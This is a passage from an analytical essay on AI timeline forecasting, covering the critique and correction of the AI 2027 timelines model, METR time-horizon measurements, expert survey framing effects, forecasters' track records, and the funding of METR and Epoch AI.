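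The AI Futures Project replies that the test changed only one of two linked numbers. It argues that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, working backwards gives a first doubling from 15 nanoseconds of about 16 years, and AI would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond test well. Zvi thinks the test shows a real but unimportant fault, since nobody planned to run the model from such a low start.

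The reply does not justify the choice of α. The April version set α to 10% in every superexponential simulation, so the forecast's range of dates did not reflect uncertainty about its value. Cotra's model had similarly fixed its rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. The curve takes 37 months to reach Lifland's threshold if α is 10%, but would take 51 months if α were 5% and 28 months if it were 15%.

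### Why would longer horizons be easier to double?

One of the write-up's arguments for superexponential growth was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal objected that this points to slower growth. If two models came out 24 months apart, the older one seven months after its training ended and the newer one just a month after, then their training ended 30 months apart. A doubling time of 4.5 months based on release dates would be 5.6 months based on when training ended. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

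Another argument for a superexponential curve was that time horizons had doubled faster since 2024. METR had warned that this might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. The AI Futures Project accepts that the acceleration is weak evidence and now relies on two conceptual arguments.

The argument from infinite horizons comes from METR's original paper. If an AI system can do everything that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, no task is too long for it, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such a system ever arrives, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. According to titotal, an infinite horizon would literally mean a task that takes a person infinite time, which makes no sense as a target. The AI Futures Project traces the disagreement to two meanings of "horizon". If it measures how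 hard a task is in itself, some task will always be too hard, but if it only compares AI with people, an AI that beats people at every length of task has no limit.

Lifland tested this idea on an imaginary team of human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. If an ordinary programmer has a chance q of finishing a task in the allotted time, the fast ones can make 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

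1 − (1 − q)^100

This is above 80% whenever q is above 1.6%, if the attempts are independent and the team can recognise a success. Lifland concludes that an AI far better than people would probably have an infinite horizon.

He may well be right, but this argument is of very little use for predicting the next few years. It implies that the curve becomes vertical at some unknown date, and growth could stay exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but thinks a gradual change is more likely.

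Its other argument is that short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while long ones depend more on planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Zvi agrees that somebody who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. titotal doubts it, because a beginner can often complete a week's work by following tutorials while a year-long project takes experience, and because AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

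Lifland also estimated how much easier each doubling gets, without knowing what his answers implied for the model. He compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks and judged that each doubling takes about 93% as much progress as the last. When he compared weeks with years, his estimate was 70%. He expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, far beyond the hours that METR has measured at 80% reliability. If he is right, existing data can neither confirm nor refute the main reason for the curve.

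The curve also behaves strangely at its far end, where the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before AI speeds up research. Companies could hardly add enough chips, data or staff in that time to explain the growth.

Some critics suspected that the model counted one acceleration twice, once by making successive doublings easier and again by making research faster. Lifland regards these as separate processes. He has a good case for the data up to 2025, because Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%, far too little to halve the doubling time. Double counting would be a more serious problem if a forecaster fitted a superexponential curve to data from after AI had begun to do much of the research, and then added a research speed-up.

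### The bug in the research speed-up

To apply the research speed-up, the program needed to know how fast algorithms improve at each stage compared with a world without AI help. Let x be the share of the required progress that developers have completed, m₀ the relative speed at the start (median about 1.1), and m₁ the relative speed when a superhuman coder arrives (Lifland's median was 8.5). The program calculated

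V = m₀^(1−x) × m₁^x

It then took the average of V and 1, on the assumption that AI does not speed up the growth of compute.

By making x negative, titotal ran the model backwards, which the forecasters had not done. V then falls below 1, which would mean that researchers before useful AI were slower than researchers with no AI at all. In this backcast, AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, which contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%. Fitting a 10% gain since 2022 would require an m₁ of only 1.17, and even a superhuman coder would then hardly speed up research.

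Lifland had intended something else. He meant to apply the formula to the extra speed that AI provides, and not to the total:

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1)^(1−x) × (m₁ − 1)^x

In this version, the relative speed never falls below 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder it is 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the published program. A reader of the critique had proposed much the same fix in June, which kept human-driven progress constant and let only the AI's contribution grow.

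At the median values of m₀ = 1.1 and m₁ = 8.5, the published formula shortens the wait by 48%, while the intended formula shortens it by 35%. The model's median required roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which would take 31 months with the bug and 39 months without it. The AI Futures Project found that fixing the bug in the full simulation made the median nine months later.

After the fix, the superexponential curve also matched METR's past measurements much better. The forecasters attribute much of this to luck, since they had not tested the fit. The exponential curve now fitted the earliest models worse, because its doubling time is much shorter than the long-run one. The forecasters argue, reasonably, that one should not demand too close a fit to a few noisy measurements, some from a different set of very short tasks. Zvi adds that a feedback loop that is only now starting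 need not fit the past at all. But the original backcast failed because of a programming error that also made the forecast dates too early, and the forecasters acknowledge that they would have found the error if they had run the check.

### A benchmark fit that the simulation did not use

The benchmarks-and-gaps method gets its name from RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores on that benchmark and estimated when they would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The forecasters guessed a ceiling of 2.0 for the curve and, as titotal points out, tested only alternatives above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, AI systems' scores were already almost at the curve's maximum.

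Lifland replied that a fit with a ceiling of about 0.5 deserves no weight because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right to reject it, but this means the choice of ceiling comes from judgement rather than from the scores.

The more surprising discovery was that the simulation did not use the fitted dates. Each forecaster had typed in a range for when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench:

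| Source of the date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to RE-Bench scores | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input to the simulation | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input to the simulation | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal called the write-up false because its summary table left out this input. titotal later acknowledged that another table did list it and apologised, but maintained that readers would still think the fitted curve fed the simulation. The AI Futures Project answers that the write-up explained why the forecasters had adjusted the fitted dates, and that two forecasters could not have had different dates if both had used the fit directly. It has since made the text clearer. Forecasters may reasonably adjust a fitted date, but an audit should then give the number the NUSAP grade of an educated guess, however many measurements the original curve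 was fitted to.

Later inputs to this method have the same weakness. The forecasters guessed the time horizon and doubling time at the point when AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench. Their median doubling time for that point was about three months, down from the 4.5 months they started with, and they used it even in simulations where the doubling time was supposed to stay constant. To estimate how long AI would take to master complex code, they again assumed a doubling time of three months, although eight more doublings on the superexponential curve would have cut it to just over one month.

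Zvi was more troubled by the thresholds. Lifland and Jurkovic chose median targets that differ by a factor of 80 for time-horizon extension, but they chose the same median, half a month, for the horizon step of benchmarks-and-gaps. He wanted to know how they could hold both sets of views.

The obstacles that remain after that step add about two years at median values, before the research speed-up. A contributor to *Comments on AI 2027* objects that lists of obstacles have a poor record, because people discover new ones once AI gets past those already known. Another contributor thinks earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed and used the same method, but got a median about three years later than Lifland's. The two forecasts could differ this much despite the shared method because nearly all the inputs were judgements.

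### The published graph

A side note in AI 2027 had a graph of METR's time horizons with a curve rising through them into 2027, but the curve did not come from the timeline model. In the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months at 15%, instead of 45 months at 10%. The graph's first version also showed the newest AI system's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest systems, whose results fitted the curve poorly.

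Lifland told titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast. But Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote AI 2027, had presented new AI systems falling on it as weak evidence for their prediction. The forecasters apologised. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with one from the model but ran out of time before publication. The forecasters later found another bug, in the program that drew the published curve, which had made growth in 2025 look faster than they intended.

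The AI 2027 forecasters respond that the curve ran above the model's typical path in 2025. A new system that landed on the curve had therefore done better than the model predicted, so they had understated their case. They are right about the direction of the evidence. But a reader who saw new results fall on the curve would have concluded that the model had passed a test, even though nobody had tested it.

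### Six curves and a "least bad" model

To show how little the past measurements settle, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them and gave the dates when each would reach the two thresholds:

| Assumption | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, from the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
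| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these fits leave out the older or the newer measurements, and each can be plausibly justified. With only 11 measurements, adding parameters does not help. A three-parameter superexponential curve and the gradual acceleration in the table fit the data almost equally well, yet by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog.

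The two sides disagree about whether the forecast is worth having. titotal would prefer no yearly forecast to one with such weak support, and advises people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland's defence, which Zvi quotes, is that the model is imperfect but the "least bad" one available. Publishing it lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. Zvi accepts that the best available model might still be useless, but thinks this one is good enough to be useful. He thinks the criticisms change the dates but not the basic picture. However, the purpose of a timeline model is to estimate those dates.

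Planning for extreme uncertainty is also difficult. The AI Futures Project notes that someone who spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years will plan very differently from someone who gives some weight to what AI companies expect. A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* interprets the advice more precisely as considering every probability distribution you cannot rule out and choosing the plan with the best worst case. Even under this interpretation, a model is useful if it rules out some distributions.

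A reader who works on AI governance admired the critique but rejected its practical conclusion. He argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people are doing nothing. In his view, no governance plan may work well for both short and long timelines, because someone who expects AGI within a few years should seek influence now, while someone who expects it in 30 years should first build expertise. Rough evidence can therefore be enough to justify a choice. He conceded that acting on short timelines that turn out to be wrong could damage the credibility of people in the field.

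The corrections lowered Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, under the time-horizon-extension method, from about 55% to about 30%. How much this matters for a decision depends on the probability at which a person would change plans. Someone who would prepare at a 10% chance should prepare under either estimate, but someone who would give up a career only if the chance were above 40% would have done so because of errors in the program.

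### What the forecasters changed

In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique did not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. The AI Futures Project eventually paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the two critics' corrections and a few smaller improvements by the forecasters moved the median for time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029.

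Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. The new version let α vary and modeled in more detail how AI speeds up research, with separate terms for researchers and accumulated knowledge. Its medians were 2029 and 2030. It also gave superexponential growth about a 90% chance of starting eventually, often only after the horizon had reached a certain length. This delayed start looked arbitrary to titotal. It follows from Lifland's view that long tasks share more skills than short ones, but it adds another uncertain input, the length at which the change begins. Lifland said that someone who rules out this kind of superexponential growth should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. His revised models gave roughly 25–40%.

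The next model, from December 2025, measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. In its median case, each doubling of the horizon takes 92% as much progress as the one before, compared with 90% in the April model. The forecasters also raised their median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. If effective compute grew steadily and AI did not speed up research, these values would put the infinite horizon 69 to 75 months away instead of 45. AI Futures Project staff had meanwhile become more confident in superexponential growth, so the longer timelines came from the other changes.

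### Predicted and measured horizons

METR's May 2026 results allow a comparison 13 months after the model's starting date. Each curve below begins at 15 minutes in April 2025.

| Curve | 80% horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 54 minutes |
| Model's exponential curve, without research speed-up | 111 minutes |
| Model's superexponential curve, without research speed-up | 141 minutes |
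| METR's 2024–2025 trend, doubling every 3.5 months | 197 minutes |
| Superexponential curve with the intended research speed-up | about 200 minutes |
| Superexponential curve with the published research speed-up | about 7.6 hours |
| Measured by METR, on its revised tasks | about 186 minutes |

The two rows with a research speed-up are approximate because they use Lifland's median values and leave out the extra months for cost and speed.

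The published median curve clearly rose too fast. In titotal's calculation with Jurkovic's values, it reached the horizon of a superhuman coder by the middle of 2026, but in May the measured horizon was still more than six doublings short of 250 hours. This is strong evidence against the version of the research speed-up that the forecasters published, which titotal had singled out. It does not refute the forecast as a whole, because superexponential growth had a probability of less than half and the median across all of Lifland's simulations was August 2027.

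Progress was also much faster than METR's long-run trend, with a measured horizon more than three times what that trend implied. titotal had thought the acceleration of 2024 might be noise or a temporary bump, but another year of fast growth makes that less likely. The forecasters' judgement was better on this point, since they based their doubling time on the recent pace. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which would put the true value between 93 and 372 minutes. Only the slowest and fastest curves in the table fall outside that range.

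The measurements give much less support to the superexponential shape. A plain exponential with METR's 3.5-month doubling time predicts the result about as well as the corrected superexponential curve does. The comparison also depends on one AI system, Claude Mythos Preview. Until METR added it to the chart, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, below even the model's exponential curve. In December 2025, readers of the forecasters' reply were discussing a return to the seven-month trend. The change of tasks also affects the comparison. If the revised tasks raised Claude Mythos Preview's horizon by 55%, as they did GPT-5's 50% horizon, its horizon on the original tasks would be 120 minutes.

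Of the two curves that fit best, the corrected superexponential reaches 250 hours by early 2027, while the exponential with a 3.5-month doubling time reaches about 18 hours. Both are beyond what METR can measure reliably, so it will need longer tasks to tell which curve is right.

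## What do expert surveys and track records reveal about forecasters' assumptions?

The wording of a question can change an expert survey's forecast date as much as the choice of growth curve changes a model's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 these researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation rather than every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

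### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which would explain the gap. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 2116 date is not a forecast of when companies will replace their workers.

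Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in the paper's preprint that some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, and that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not tasks. The order of the questions may matter too. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

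The gap has appeared in every survey in the series:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 21% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 17% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 15% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 10% |

The 2016 response rate is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The last row is from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, collected the answers in that row in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

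Respondents do not seem to derive their general forecasts from their specific ones. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of 18 individual tasks moved later. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years to go, compared with 24 years from direct questions about tasks and 93 years from questions about occupations.

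A looser definition of AGI can lead some researchers to say that it already exists. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. The sample is small, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference between that answer and a date of 2042.

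### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked each timing question in two ways. A random half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

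The half of respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance in 2040, while the half who gave probabilities reached it in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight because Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate. That weighting is an assumption, and changing it could move the date anywhere within a 17-year range, which is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

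The shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is better supported, because both surveys asked the question in both ways. Even the later of the two 2023 results was a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that nobody had statistically tested the difference between the two framings in the 2016 survey. That difference has since appeared in two more surveys, with more than 800 people in each group in 2023, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

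### Who answers?

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be badly off if people with unusual views were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting enthusiasts for the topic. They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

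Differences between respondents and invitees skew the average forecast only if the groups' forecasts differ. Most of these differences showed no significant link with the forecasts, but respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question. If people in Asia and people who studied there are roughly the same group, they made up about 46% of invitees, and correcting for the gap would make the average date less than a year earlier.

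This check cannot detect bias in who was invited to take the survey. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented.

Surveys that recruit respondents differently can produce very different dates. At about the same time as the latest AI Impacts survey, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, while AI Impacts got 2042 using almost the same definition. Most of the AI Digest respondents were early in their careers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Neither group is a random sample of people who understand AI, and it isn't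 clear what such a sample would look like.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can score short-term forecasts and see who changes their mind. Its experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050, with AGI counted as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that it exists. This rule gives the question a way to resolve, but it also means that panellists have to forecast one another's opinions.

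The institute has had trouble reporting such answers. It asked which of several scenarios the state of AI in 2030 would most resemble, and first presented the 23% result for "rapid" progress as the probability of that scenario. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reworded this after criticism, partly from titotal. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

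The two statements can be far apart. Take an expert who thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and that 20% would see it even if it didn't. If she gives rapid progress a 5% chance, she expects this share of the panel to choose it:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

Another expert could give the same answer while believing that rapid progress has a 25% chance, if they think only 4% of the panel would report rapid progress when it hadn't happened. A reader can't work out the probability an expert gives to rapid progress without knowing how reliable that expert thinks the panel is.

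On questions that have resolved, typical experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) have often predicted too little progress on benchmarks. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise proves little about a forecaster, but the errors on benchmarks have tended to be underestimates. There is much less evidence so far about how well the panel forecasts the adoption of AI or its effects on society.

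### One year of predictions, scored

AI Digest's respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
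| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters expected too little progress in cybersecurity and computer use, too much in fixing software, and far too much public concern. Their best results, on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, need some qualification. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% by the time the survey's reference figures were updated, so later respondents had an easier question. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have done better.

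Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain part of the SWE-bench forecast error. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. But Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so a score near the forecast was achievable.

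The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because of the starting figure in the survey. The survey showed respondents OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion by December. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they saw. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion, which removes about half of the error when measured as a ratio. The other half arose because respondents underestimated how fast the companies would grow.

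Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Anyone forecasting a company's own ratings is partly forecasting what the company will choose to report.

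### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and concluded that the quantities predicted for 2025 had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the figure to about 75%. If both figures are averages since publication, progress between the two gradings was faster than 75% of the predicted pace.

In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace they would arrive in March 2028, and at 75% in late 2027. This calculation assumes that the delay stays proportional, but the scenario's speed depends increasingly on AI doing the research, so a small early delay could grow.

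Progress can fall below 100% of the scenario's pace without the forecast having failed. Lifland's overall median of 2030, for example, would correspond to between 33% and 40% of that pace, so progress was faster than he expected. The result therefore counts against reading the scenario as a central forecast, but it supports the authors' view that AI would advance quickly.

The graders had written the predictions themselves and had a reputation at stake in the result. They also had to choose which predictions to count, how to turn each one into a pace, and how to average them. Admitting to 65% is some evidence of candour, but someone else should repeat the exercise with the same list of predictions to see whether they get a similar figure.

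The group's forecasts have continued to change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title gives no probability, so scoring the prediction later will require the underlying probability distribution.

### What can a good record show?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in the 2040s, but old predictions that have already failed are easier to study. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI from the previous six decades and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. This looks like a habit of choosing dates close enough to be interesting but too far away for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The latest AI Impacts median, 18 years ahead, also fits the pattern, but so would an accurate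 forecast made 18 years before the event. The pattern is therefore only a reason to ask for the evidence behind a date.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. Katja Grace later discovered that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, which did not separate the two groups, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Short-term forecasting scores help us judge rival long-term views only if those views make different short-term predictions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to master every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but did not score significantly better or worse. Forecasters can also agree about future benchmark scores and still have different timelines. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about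 how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

Suppose one view gives each of several benchmark results a 70% chance and a rival view gives each 50%. Each success then favours the first view by a factor of 1.4, and five independent successes favour it by a factor of 5.4. If both views give 70%, the factor is 1, and no number of successes favours either view. To learn who is right about AGI, one would have to score questions on which the two sides' forecasts differ, such as how much of a company's research AI can do without help.

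Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, similarly complain that expert surveys show that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds. They propose asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack. A mixed group would then map which advances depend on which others, and watch for advances that many others depend on. This makes better use of what experts know, but it doesn't produce a date, and the map is itself a set of assumptions that would need testing.

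### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also come true because people believed it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan around this pace, so that each would have its part of the next generation of chips ready on time. The long success of his prediction, known as Moore's law, is therefore evidence of the industry's coordination as well as his foresight.

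The effect on a forecaster's score is easy to work out. Let T₀ be the date when AGI would arrive if nobody forecast it, and F the forecast. Suppose that people's reactions move the true date a fraction b of the way towards F:

T = (1 − b) × T₀ + b × F

The forecaster's error is then

T − F = (1 − b) × (T₀ − F)

If b is 0.3, a forecast that would have been ten years too early misses by only seven, because the early date attracted money and talent. If the forecast instead serves as a warning that leads governments to slow AI down, b is negative. With b at −0.3, the same forecast misses by 13 years, so the forecaster gets a worse score than if everybody had ignored the warning.

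Nobody has measured b for AI timelines, and it may differ between audiences. An investor who reads a forecast of 2028 may build a data centre, while a regulator may draft a licensing law. Conditional forecasts avoid part of this difficulty because a forecaster can give one date if the law passes and another if it doesn't.

### Should policymakers use the probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can rest on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on judgement. They think that forecasts of extinction from AI have neither suitable past events nor a well-tested theory to draw on, so they rest on judgement alone, and that forecasters cannot show their judgement is reliable for events of this kind. They also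 consider it illegitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom based on a probability it cannot justify to them.

Grace and colleagues report that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In related research, members of the public gave answers almost a million times smaller when the question included examples of other unlikely events. It is hard to tell from track records who is right. If forecasters assigned 3% to each of a set of independent risks, about 100 of those risks would have to pass without incident before we could reject their figure at the usual 5% level.

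Forecasters reply that officials, companies and people choosing careers already act on beliefs about when AI will arrive and what it will do. Asking for numbers makes those beliefs explicit, lets outsiders compare groups, and eventually shows whose forecasts to trust. They find conditional forecasts most useful, such as estimates of how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

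The objection is strongest for extinction and weakest for next year's benchmarks, where forecasts resolve quickly and have been roughly right. AGI timelines fall in between. How reliable a probability has to be also depends on the decision, as Rudner argued about evidence in general. Suppose a measure would certainly prevent the harm and costs 1% as much as the harm would. It is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 1%, which is true on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If the measure cost only 0.1% as much as the harm, both groups should support it, so their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision.

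Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They would also set triggers for reconsidering a plan, for example when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. Their position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's in practice than in principle, because Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

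Triggers give less warning when progress is faster. A trigger set at a time horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, comes only 1.6 doublings before the 250 hours that Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needs. That leaves about five months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and less than a year if it doubles every 197. A regulator who needs five years to put a safety measure in place cannot wait for the trigger and has to rely on a forecast.

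## Who produces the forecasts, and how do their interests bear on the results?

A regulator who has to rely on a forecast will probably end up relying on METR or Epoch AI, whichever forecast she chooses. In METR's *Why donate?*, the organisation tells donors that its time-horizon research is "now central to forecasts" of AI's transformative effects, which is hardly an exaggeration. Epoch AI supplies most published figures for training compute. Much of the quantitative work discussed so far uses data from one or the other:

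| Work | What it takes from METR or Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's timeline models | METR's time horizons; the first model also used its RE-Bench scores |
| Whitfill and colleagues' compute-slowdown model | METR's time horizons |
| Crox's update of Davidson's takeoff model | Epoch AI's growth figures |
| GATE | Epoch AI built it |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Epoch AI's database of models |
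| AI Digest's survey | Questions about METR's RE-Bench and Epoch AI's FrontierMath |

The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts collect judgements instead, though many of their respondents have presumably seen METR's chart. The laboratories make forecasts too, and according to Sarma and colleagues, some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

The field is small enough that people move between these organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who built Biological Anchors, is now on METR's technical staff. So is the economist Tom Cunningham, who came from OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). A METR researcher also co-wrote the compute-slowdown paper. Experienced people can therefore check one another's work, but they may share blind spots.

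### Who pays for the data?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that depends mainly on donations. Its *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving that add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of it from October 2026. These grants make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Their share of its total income must be lower because Epoch AI also sells its work, but outsiders can't calculate that share because it does not publish its prices.

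Epoch AI's clients include companies whose progress it measures. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and has also worked for investment firms, including Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it can publish. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

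Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it means that Epoch AI gains financially when investors expect faster progress, and some of those investors are its clients. Since it doesn't publish the size of the holdings, outsiders can't tell whether the effect is trivial.

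METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. At the time of *FYI*, an earlier fundraising post, it was still open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

The ban covers donations made "by or at the direction of" such employees, so it doesn't seem to cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers independently decide to support METR. METR's funders include several pooled funds.

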